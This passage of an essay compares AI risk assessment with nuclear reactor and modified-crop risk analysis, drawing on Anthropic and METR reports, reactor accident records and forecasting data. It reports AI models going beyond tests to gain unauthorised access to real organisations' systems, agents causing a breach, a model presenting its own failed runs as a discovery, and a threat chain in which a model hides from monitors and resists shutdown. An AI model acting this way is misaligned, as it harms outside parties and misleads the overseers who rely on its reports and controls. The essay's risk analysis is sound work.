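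By August Anthropic had more capable models, and it changed two of these ratings. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, explains that the rating for misalignment, the new name for the sabotage threat, rose from very low to low. The assessment of known chemical and biological weapons also became worse in retrospect, because Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. An event tree would have had a branch for that safeguard, and for eleven months the analysts would have given it the wrong probability. Writing down a pathway therefore does not help much unless someone checks that its safeguards are working.

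Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August divides misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended, into three kinds and makes a separate argument about each:

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about it | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
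| Unknown, severe and present only in some situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Much of this depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine the checks Anthropic relies on. If that claim is false, the tests that found no severe misalignment and the monitoring meant to catch its effects could both fail for the same reason. Suppose that each would miss a dangerous model one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both miss it one time in 100. If covert ability causes half the failures of each, the chance that both miss it is about

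0.05 + (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.0525

or 1 in 19, which is five times as high. This is the problem of the shared maintenance crew again. Anthropic seems aware of it, since the first limitation it lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

Anthropic also claims that its threat modelling is "sufficient", meaning that the eight pathways cover enough of the danger. It supports this mainly by arguing that it searched carefully. Rasmussen's team had a better argument for completeness, because a large release from a reactor could happen only if the fuel melted. The closest equivalent for AI is concealment. A model that cannot hide what it is doing would probably be caught even on an unlisted pathway, unless the harm was done before anyone could respond.

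### What METR could check

Anthropic asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to review its arguments. The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), was of a separate document on Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly but could have added more analysis in places. METR (2026) then reviewed the February section on automated research and wrote a second version of its assessment to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make.

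The reviewers did not always see the underlying evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August document. The company could veto or redact their review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers in this position can find a gap in an argument but not a test result that the company has misread or left out.

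METR had much more access, including extensive non-public data, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The weak step was therefore measuring how far the models had already progressed towards speeding up research. By August, the models were scoring close to the maximum on Anthropic's best tests of this ability, so the tests could no longer show how much they had improved.

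### What current models have done

The behaviour of existing models provides the best evidence for the early steps in these pathways. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off the safeguards Anthropic applies to its generally released models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

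Nine of 43 runs is 21 percent, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent. This rate applies to a model that has a hacking task, an open connection and no safeguards. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, it is the frequency of one branch after several earlier ones have gone wrong. Using 21 percent as the chance that Claude misbehaves in an ordinary office would be a serious mistake.

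Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found four more cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It later found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found the same four cases and no others as serious.

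In these cases the model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the real internet. One evaluation partner had built all four tests, so the incidents share a cause and should not count as four independent failures. They are also weaker evidence of a bad motive than of a failed barrier, because a model that believes its targets are imaginary may attack them without meaning harm. They show that two safeguards people might have treated as separate, the isolated network and the model's own restraint, failed together once the information about the network was wrong.

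The missed transcripts are another reason for caution about using an absence of incidents as evidence. Anthropic had disclosed three cases in July, a quarter fewer than the total.

### How far the evidence reaches towards extinction

A chain from today's systems to human extinction would need these steps and several others. The evidence for them is very uneven:

| Link | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
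| A system takes harmful actions that nobody authorised | Observed in tests that reached real organisations |
| It can break into well-protected systems | OpenAI judges that Astra can, given the right tools and access |
| It hides what it is doing from people watching for it | Anthropic thinks strong ability of this kind is unlikely in its models, but treats it as a main source of doubt |
| It keeps itself running while people try to stop it | Mixed experiments on older systems, and OpenAI still calls its tiers for loss of control exploratory |
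| It causes deaths on a global scale | No observations, and the route depends on which weapon or other means it uses |
| Nobody survives | No observations |

The first two rows have changed a great deal since 2025, and a sceptic can no longer call them speculative, but the last two have hardly changed. OpenAI counts a harm as severe when it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, which is far short of extinction. Even for new chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic considers damage far beyond that of COVID-19, the company calls its own threat model inherently uncertain. To trace a pathway to extinction, an analyst would also have to explain how the harm reached isolated populations and why no one contained it.

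Progress on the early links should still raise the estimate for the whole chain. If an assessor had given the first two links a 50 percent chance each and now treats both as certain, the estimate becomes four times as high, but it still depends on guesses about the remaining links.

### Do expert guesses become knowledge in a diagram?

A critic of SaferAI's cyber models asked whether it would be more accurate to show experts a new AI model and ask them directly how much damage it would do each year. Experts who answer this broad question can allow for how criminals and defenders would react, which the formula leaves out. The critic also distrusted the agreement that narrow questions produce. If experts agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the modellers have settled that dispute for them by choosing the diagram.

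The modellers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer a broad one may each be imagining a different attack. They cited research from the 1980s and 1990s in which breaking a question into parts improved people's estimates. But they had not compared the two methods on AI, because experts' time is expensive, and they conceded that gains on the individual steps might be lost when they combined the steps. The obvious test seems to be to ask the same expert both the broad question and the narrow ones. If the expert puts the total at $10 million but their answers to the separate steps multiply to $100 million, at least one of those answers is wrong, and the expert can look for it.

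A diagram also helps researchers decide what to study next. Suppose a chain has five links. The estimates for four of them might be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, and the estimate for the fifth by a factor of 30. If the errors are independent, they combine on a logarithmic scale to give a total error of about

e^√(4 × (ln 2)² + (ln 30)²) ≈ 39

so the final figure might be wrong by a factor of 39. Measuring one of the first four links perfectly would only reduce this to 37. Measuring the fifth would reduce it to 4. The diagram contains no new facts about any link, but it shows that most of the possible measurements would be nearly useless.

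Researchers can follow that advice for cyber attacks by replacing the guesses with how often real attackers succeed. This is harder for loss of control, because the least certain steps in the pathway come last and nobody can safely let them happen. Researchers can still test something close to those steps, for example by measuring how long a system keeps running on a sealed network while engineers try to shut it down.

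## Do lists of pathways capture the accidents that happen?

Analysts cannot melt a reactor core or let an AI system escape just to check their event trees. But reactors have now run for a combined total of more than 20,000 years, and farmers have grown genetically modified crops since the 1990s, so anyone can compare the pathways listed for these two technologies with what went wrong.

### Four reactor accidents

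At Browns Ferry in March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks around cables set fire to the foam sealant. The fire disabled one reactor's emergency cooling because cables for systems meant to back each other up ran close together. Operators prevented core damage by improvising with other pumps.

Rasmussen's team had missed this sequence, although Wellock recounts that Epler had already included electrical fires in his 1969 estimate of how often shutdown systems would fail. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), an NRC report, calls the final study's analysis of the fire cursory. Analysts developed detailed fire models only later, and these showed that fires can add significantly to the risk. The NRC's assurance in 1975 that the fire made no real difference to the results therefore looks overconfident.

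The main sequence of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was on the list. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The Reactor Safety Study had drawn attention to small leaks and human error, and Wellock credits it with identifying the weaknesses behind the accident.

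The first part of the Three Mile Island accident had already happened in 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there closed off the leak in time. Engineers wrote warnings afterwards, but these never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, a review of Wellock's history of nuclear risk, describes a later failure at Davis-Besse in which a relief valve stuck open again.

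Analysts had paid less attention to operators switching off working equipment. *PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake* (Siu, Compton and colleagues, 2016) still lists this as a problem that probabilistic safety assessment cannot routinely handle.

Chernobyl is harder to classify because specialists knew about the crucial design flaw, but the operators had no assessment that included it. In April 1986, they ran an electrical test at very low power with the emergency cooling switched off. In that type of reactor, the power rose as cooling water boiled away, and the control rods could briefly raise it further as they entered the core. When the operators tried to shut the reactor down, the power surged and the reactor exploded. Soviet physicists had observed the control-rod effect at another plant in 1983, but the designers had not corrected it and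 the operators did not understand the danger.

The American studies did not cover Soviet designs, so they could hardly have listed this accident. But they also concentrated on reactors at full power, which left a related gap. According to Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, the NRC began to study low power and shutdown after French analysts showed around 1990 that the risk in those conditions could be comparable to the risk at full power.

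TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plant, had listed the sequence that occurred there in 2011 but not its cause. It had considered what would happen if a reactor lost all electric power and could no longer cool its fuel. The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, part of an American study of the accident, reports that TEPCO put the frequency of core damage at about one in a million per reactor-year. But the company left out earthquakes and floods, and it assumed that a reactor without power could borrow some from its neighbour. Three cores melted after the earthquake and a 15-metre tsunami left units 1 to 4 without any emergency power, a loss described by Kondo (2013), the chairman of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission.

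The tsunami disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators in one afternoon. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, uses these generators to show how assuming that failures are independent can understate risk. If each had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, exactly 12 would fail in the same year about once in 85 billion years.

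In 2008, TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi site, but managers doubted the assumptions and asked for more study. Siu, Compton and colleagues write that analysts elsewhere also "generally discounted" external floods before the accident, even though floodwater had entered the Blayais plant in France in 1999.

### Predicted and observed core melts

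The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, counted 20,551 reactor-years of operation up to January 2026. Raju lists eight commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel melted: two at Saint-Laurent in France, one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany, and three at Fukushima in 2011. There have been no more since then.

These reactors were of very different kinds. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, in *How Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, note that the French ones used gas for cooling and graphite to sustain the chain reaction. Rasmussen's team studied light-water reactors, which use ordinary water for both purposes. If light-water reactors account for about three-quarters of the world's experience, which is only a rough assumption, the rates are:

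| Reactors included | Fukushima counts as | Core melts | Reactor-years | One melt per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | Three | 8 | 20,551 | 2,600 |
| All types | One | 6 | 20,551 | 3,400 |
| Light-water only | Three | 5 | 15,400 | 3,100 |
| Light-water only | One | 3 | 15,400 | 5,100 |
| Boiling-water with containments like Fukushima's, to 2011 | Three | 3 | 1,900 | 630 |
| Boiling-water with containments like Fukushima's, to 2011 | One | 1 | 1,900 | 1,900 |

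Rasmussen's team predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, with an upper limit of one in 4,000. The core-melt rate in light-water reactors is within that limit if Fukushima counts as one accident, but above it if Fukushima counts as three. *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal article, compared the team's study with experience up to then and concluded that its central estimate could not be too low by more than a factor of four. Counting Fukushima as one accident, the estimate now appears too low by almost exactly that factor.

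But three accidents are too few to give a precise rate, and are compatible with anything from about one in 2,000 to one in 19,000. If the predicted rate of one in 20,000 were right, the chance of three or more separate light-water accidents by now would be about 4 percent. The study was probably too optimistic, as the Lewis reviewers had thought possible, but the record does not show by how much.

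Raju argues that Fukushima should count as three accidents, because each reactor also contributed its own years of operation to the total. That is right for calculating the average rate per reactor. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they are much weaker evidence than three separate accidents would be, and a formula that treats them as independent will produce too much confidence in the estimate.

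The definition of an accident matters just as much. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, counts three major accidents, or about one per 6,900 reactor-years. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core-damage events up to 2021, treating Fukushima as a single event, or one per 1,900 reactor-years.

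### Why the statistical studies disagree

Raju argues that the record rules out the industry's estimates with extremely high confidence. The French company Areva, for example, estimated that its new EPR design would suffer core damage about once in 1.4 million reactor-years. Raju first assumes that every reactor has the same constant accident rate, then allows for large improvements over time and differences between regions, and reaches the same conclusion.

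NRC staff object to averaging accident rates across the world's reactors. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues found that recent estimates for American plants ranged from about one core-damage accident in 250,000 reactor-years to one in 10,000, because risk depends heavily on the details of each plant's design and site. Engineers have also changed the plants since the early accidents. A worldwide average is therefore a poor guide to decisions about one plant, such as whether to replace a pump.

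This is a good objection to using the average for decisions about a single plant, but it does not show that the predictions were right. If many more cores melt than the separate estimates imply, some of the estimates must be wrong. The NRC paper itself accepts that a large gap should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods. TEPCO's figure fits the record especially badly. If every reactor in the world had been as safe as TEPCO thought its own were, the chance of even one core melt in 20,551 reactor-years would have been only 2 percent. The accidents cannot show that Areva was wrong about the EPR, because they happened in much older designs and no EPR had started up when Raju wrote. They do show that such figures deserve suspicion until analysts explain what they left out.

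Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, tried to measure the improvement. They counted ten core melts, with Fukushima as one, and compared several models:

| Assumption | Effect of Fukushima on the estimated rate |
|---|---|
| The rate never changes | Up 8 percent |
| The rate falls steadily over time | More than triples |
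| Recent years count for more than distant ones | Up tenfold |

In the second model the rate halves about every six years and reaches one in 31,000 by 2011, close to the figures from probabilistic risk assessments. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer the third model, because mostly the same reactors operate from year to year, so the yearly counts are not independent. A new accident affects the estimates so differently because a model fitted to a long period with few accidents predicts very few, and one more then changes its estimate a great deal.

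From the end of 2012 to January 2026, reactors ran for another 5,304 reactor-years without a core melt. At Raju's average rate, the chance of that was about 6 percent, or 12 percent if Fukushima is counted as one accident. This suggests some improvement but does not establish it.

In *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, Bizet and Lévêque (2016) conclude that there is still no agreement on the probability of a major nuclear accident. For a fleet of 400 reactors, they describe a range from one major accident every 25 years to one every 2,500 years.

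### Surprises with modified crops

Most of the well-known failures with modified crops involved pathways that people had foreseen. One was StarLink, a Bt maize whose toxin broke down slowly in digestion, as some food allergens do, so in 1998 the EPA approved it for animal feed but not for human food. Two years later campaigners found traces of it in taco shells, and companies recalled hundreds of products. Government scientists tested the blood of people who reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that the toxin had caused them, although the test could not rule this out completely.

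The EPA had correctly identified the possible allergy, but it wrongly assumed that farmers, truck drivers and grain merchants could keep one variety of maize apart from all the others. More tests of the toxin would not have revealed that mistake.

Creeping bentgrass escaped in a similar way. The company Scotts developed a weedkiller-tolerant version for golf courses and planted it in Oregon. Assessors knew that its pollen could reach wild relatives, but they underestimated how far it would travel. In 2004, EPA researchers reported that it had fertilised test plants 21 kilometres away, much farther than small trials had suggested. Wind also scattered the seed, and the grass has since established itself along irrigation canals, where it is a nuisance to farmers.

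Weeds became resistant to the weedkiller glyphosate without taking any gene from a crop. Farmers who grew crops modified to tolerate glyphosate sprayed it year after year, and the few weeds that could survive it multiplied. Weed scientists had warned of this, but Monsanto researchers argued in 1997 that such resistance was unlikely to become common. More than 50 weed species now have resistant populations, some of which evolved where nobody grew modified crops. This pathway was listed but judged rare, and American regulators did little to manage it.

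Regulators took resistant insects much more seriously. The EPA required farmers to plant some ordinary maize as a refuge near their Bt maize. Insects without resistance survive there and mate with the few resistant ones, and if the Bt plants are toxic enough, most of the offspring still die on them. Regulators followed this approach closely for the European corn borer, and it kept the pest largely under control in the United States for two decades. They had identified the same pathway for the corn rootworm, but the plants produced too weak a dose against it, and the EPA compromised on the size of the refuges. Most of its scientific advisers wanted them to cover half of each farm's maize, but the agency settled for 20 percent. By 2011 researchers had found resistant rootworms in Iowa.

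The monarch butterfly may be the best example of a missed pathway. While 29 scientists measured Bt pollen on milkweed, farmers were adopting weedkiller-tolerant crops and killing the milkweed when they sprayed their fields. Pleasants and Oberhauser later estimated that milkweed in the Midwest fell by 58 percent between 1999 and 2010. Biologists still dispute how much this loss contributed to the monarch's decline, but it was probably a greater threat than the pollen. The scientists answered the pollen question well, and their finding that many monarchs lay eggs inside fields made the loss of milkweed there more worrying.

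None of these cases has turned into a known danger to people who eat the crops. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed more than 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that foods from modified crops were less safe than conventional ones. The committee also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten these foods since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten far less of them, and found no pattern that suggested harm. A later EU-funded study found no adverse effects in rats fed one type of modified maize for two years. Small long-term effects are difficult to exclude, and the evidence covers only crops that companies have sold. Whether glyphosate causes cancer is a separate dispute about a weedkiller that people also spray on unmodified land.

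### AI harms outside the tracked categories

In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots, alleging that one of them had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury ruled on the claim. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California brought a similar case against OpenAI, which denied responsibility.

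Even if every allegation is true, these deaths fall outside the categories of severe harm that OpenAI tracks, which start at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The definition in its legal framework starts at more than 50 deaths, but they must occur in a single incident.

A harm that affects one user at a time can therefore become very large without qualifying as a severe incident. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With 800 million users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate does not show that the chatbot caused their distress. But if its replies led to one additional death a week for every 100,000 of those people, a rate invented here for illustration, there would be more than 600 additional deaths a year, and none would count as a severe incident.

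Companies' lists of severe risks don't cover everything they considered, because they have other safety teams and rules for ordinary harms. Researchers at DeepMind warned in 2021 that people who treat a chatbot as human may rely on it in unsafe ways. OpenAI was already testing how its models responded to users who mentioned self-harm when it acknowledged, in August 2025, that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which lonely users are likely to have. It later added emotional reliance to its standard tests. As with StarLink, people had foreseen the harm, but the safeguard failed in ordinary use.

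The 2026 breach of Hugging Face was closer to the official list, since OpenAI did track hacking ability. But no criminal was directing the agents. Their misaligned behaviour belonged to the risks from autonomous action, which OpenAI had listed separately as a research category and given less attention than hacking.

### Wider margins or unspecified fears?

Someone who believes that nobody can describe the worst dangers might see these cases as support. On this view, experts overlooked a fire, a wave and the loss of a butterfly's food plant, so they will presumably also overlook whatever an advanced AI does.

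None of these accidents depended on a mechanism unknown to science, and in most of them somebody had already described the step that the assessment missed. Epler had named electrical fires, TEPCO's engineers had calculated the height of the tsunami, and Soviet physicists had seen the control rods behave unexpectedly. Assessors usually erred by setting too narrow a scope, for instance by studying one reactor at a time or by testing a toxin without considering how merchants handle grain.

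Hindsight makes the missing links look easier to find than they were. Experts issue so many warnings that, after an accident, one of them nearly always turns out to have been right. TEPCO's managers could not have known which of the warnings they received would matter. The record shows that people could have stated the missing links, but not that a better committee would have found them all in time.

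That is a good argument for wide margins. For light-water reactors, the Reactor Safety Study's estimate was too low by a factor of about four on the favourable count. TEPCO's was about 200 times lower than the observed light-water rate, because it left out whole classes of causes. It is also an argument for protection that works whatever the cause. At Fukushima, one generator at unit 6 survived the tsunami and supplied both units 5 and 6, and neither core melted. *Resilient design in nuclear energy* (Ayoub, Wainwright and colleagues, 2024) recommends measures that assume accidents may happen despite every effort to prevent them. An engineer can justify a different kind of generator on higher ground without predicting a tsunami. An unspecified fear can be useful to that extent, but nobody can use it to estimate how likely a disaster is or to decide when the protection is sufficient.

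Rasmussen's team argued that any large radioactive release from a reactor must come from overheated fuel. That argument did not depend on a complete list of causes, and it held at Chernobyl and Fukushima even though the assessments had missed the causes of those accidents. AI developers know of no similar stage that every catastrophe would have to pass through, so they have more reason than reactor owners to allow for pathways they have missed, but much less basis for calculating how large the allowance should be.

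## May an assessment assume capabilities that do not yet exist?

The cables, tsunamis and weedkillers that nuclear and crop assessors misjudged already existed, so anyone who thought of them could have studied them. AI assessors often have to consider an ability that no system has yet. Nordmann thought hypothetical abilities were a poor basis for duties today, whereas MIRI's whole case concerns systems that nobody has built.

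People on both sides often run three assumptions together: that a dangerous ability will arrive, that a system or its user will do harm with it, and that defences will stay as they are. Each needs its own evidence, because the chance of harm is

P(ability arrives) × P(harmful use, if it arrives) × P(defences fail, if both happen)

Suppose an AI system that could find a way into any hospital's computers has a 50 percent chance of being built. If it is built, there is a 20 percent chance that someone will try to use it for harm, and a 30 percent chance that the hospital's defences will then fail. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 3 percent chance of harm overall. If the system arrived next month, the first figure would become 100 percent and the overall chance would double to 6 percent. But hospitals could use the same system to find and repair their own weaknesses. If that reduced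 the chance of the defences failing to 10 percent, the overall chance would be 2 percent, lower than before the system arrived. If instead anyone could download the system, and the chance of harmful use rose to 60 percent while the defences stayed as they were, the overall chance would be 18 percent.

It therefore seems reasonable for assessors to assume a future capability, provided they describe it precisely enough to test whether it exists yet. They also have to argue separately about how people would use it and what would hinder them.

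### What forecasters expected

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts debated the chance of extinction, also asked about the near future. Its 169 participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the chances that participants had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

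| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. All four results came from progress in language models, so someone who misjudged those models once would be wrong four times. Multiplying the four chances, which gives 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, therefore overstates the experts' advantage, at about 65 to one. If the four results would either all happen or all fail to happen, only the least likely one would count, and the ratio would be 8.6 to 2.3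 in the experts' favour, or less than four to one. This is a good but not overwhelming reason to trust the experts more about AI progress.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so the record does not show that technology always arrives early. In 2024 machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all the questions, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. An assessor without special knowledge should probably start from the trend and explain any departure from it.

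The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about extinction. The accuracy scores combine questions about AI with questions about nuclear weapons and hydrogen, which weakens this evidence. But the finding makes sense if views about extinction depend largely on motives and defences, which none of the AI questions tested.

Someone who has underestimated AI can also overcorrect. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted about 24 hours on software tasks by the end of the year. In February METR estimated that a new Claude model had reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called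 the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks were new and harder, but the January forecast now looks better than its correction. The February estimate had been a weak reason to change the forecast so much, since its margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours.

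### What AI could do by late 2026

Time horizons are still growing very fast overall. METR (2026) reported that they doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues now find that they double about every 3.6 months.

A blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026), checked these measurements in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. However, if the human times are consistently too long or too short, the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

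The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks taking 30. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The trend in time horizons is good evidence that AI is improving quickly, but it does not reliably predict the month in which a particular ability will arrive.

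Mathematics has moved faster still. By autumn 2026, AI systems had gone from the Olympiad, a contest for school students, to producing new research. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model helped solve long-standing open problems. In October the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it made progress on about 9 percent of them. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

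The same models do much worse at ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave them its own staff's tasks, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements, which Epoch counts as a failure because a person would still have to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of its runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

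Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including newer versions of both leaders. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. This result partly reflects selection, because Epoch had already dropped a chart-making task that an earlier Claude model could usually do. If researchers remove every task that AI masters, AI will always fail the ones that remain. However, Epoch pays people to do the remaining tasks.

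Other tests show a similar gap. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One likely reason is that developers can train a model on millions of problems whose answers a computer can check, but they can't automatically check whether a research plan was good. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares popular extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated length of tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time is 33 times what OpenAI found and 41 times what Google found.

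AI is also getting better at open-ended work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often AI completes freelance projects, such as architecture or animation, at least as well as a paid professional. The best rate rose from 2.5 percent when the test came out to 15.8 percent. AI still fails most of these projects, but it would be unwise to assume that this will continue.

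MIRI's argument depends most on the assumption that AI will take over AI research and then improve faster and faster. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

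Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that readers might draw. One is that AI will soon do all AI research, which Davidson now finds much more likely. The other is that progress will then keep accelerating, which depends on how strongly each improvement feeds the next. Suppose each improvement makes possible a further one r times as large. If r is 0.8, the gains add up to

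1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

times the first improvement and then fade away. If r is above 1, they keep growing until something else stops them. One observed doubling of speed is compatible with either. Davidson thinks it rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would hold research back from the start, but not that the shortage will matter later.

### What progress leaves open

Evidence about an AI system's motives has to come from cases in which systems could choose to misbehave, such as the breach of Hugging Face. A proof written on request does not show what the system that wrote it would try to do if nobody were watching.

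In most of the tests nobody tries to stop the model, so they also provide little evidence about defences. A system trying to stay out of human control would face people who changed their plans in response, and the outcome of a step might not be clear for weeks. That seems closer to running a research project than to proving a theorem. The poor results on open-ended work are therefore some reason to think that the final steps towards loss of control are further off than the results in mathematics suggest.

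They are not a strong reason. Cotra points out that people divide most very long projects into pieces of a few weeks or less, so a team of AI systems might complete a project far longer than any of them could manage alone. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. An AI system's poor judgement also offers no protection against a criminal who supplies the judgement and uses the system only for the technical work.

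### Nanomachines and mirror bacteria

AI is not the first technology that people have feared before it existed. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined a machine of about a billion atoms that could put together a million atoms a second, and so build a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. Ten hours allow 36 doublings, so one machine would become

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

Drexler calculated that the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they did not run out of raw materials first. The prospect of such machines consuming everything alive became known as "grey goo".

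Nobody has built a molecular machine that roams around and copies itself. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in the early 2000s that such machines were chemically impossible. Drexler disagreed, but came to think the scenario unimportant for a different reason. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Phoenix and Drexler argued that molecular manufacturing would not need these machines, because a fixed factory supplied with special materials would be more efficient and could not replicate out of control. Someone could still build a dangerous replicator on purpose, they argued, but it would be very difficult and offer little reward. They considered new weapons a more serious worry.

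Drexler could therefore assume that the ability would arrive and still conclude that a later step in the pathway was unlikely, since hardly anyone would want to use the ability in the dangerous way. That step is much more likely for AI, because customers pay for systems that act on their own for long periods, which gives companies a strong reason to build them.

Mirror-image bacteria are a better model for assessing something that does not yet exist. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and all known life uses the same form of its main building blocks. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) against making bacteria out of the opposite forms, even though they thought nobody would be able to do so for at least a decade.

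Their pathway begins with immune systems, which recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules and might not detect mirror-image bacteria. The bacteria could then infect people, animals and plants. They could also spread in the wild, because the viruses and other organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack them. The scientists recommended that nobody make such bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. They did not object to research on mirror-image molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as medicines.

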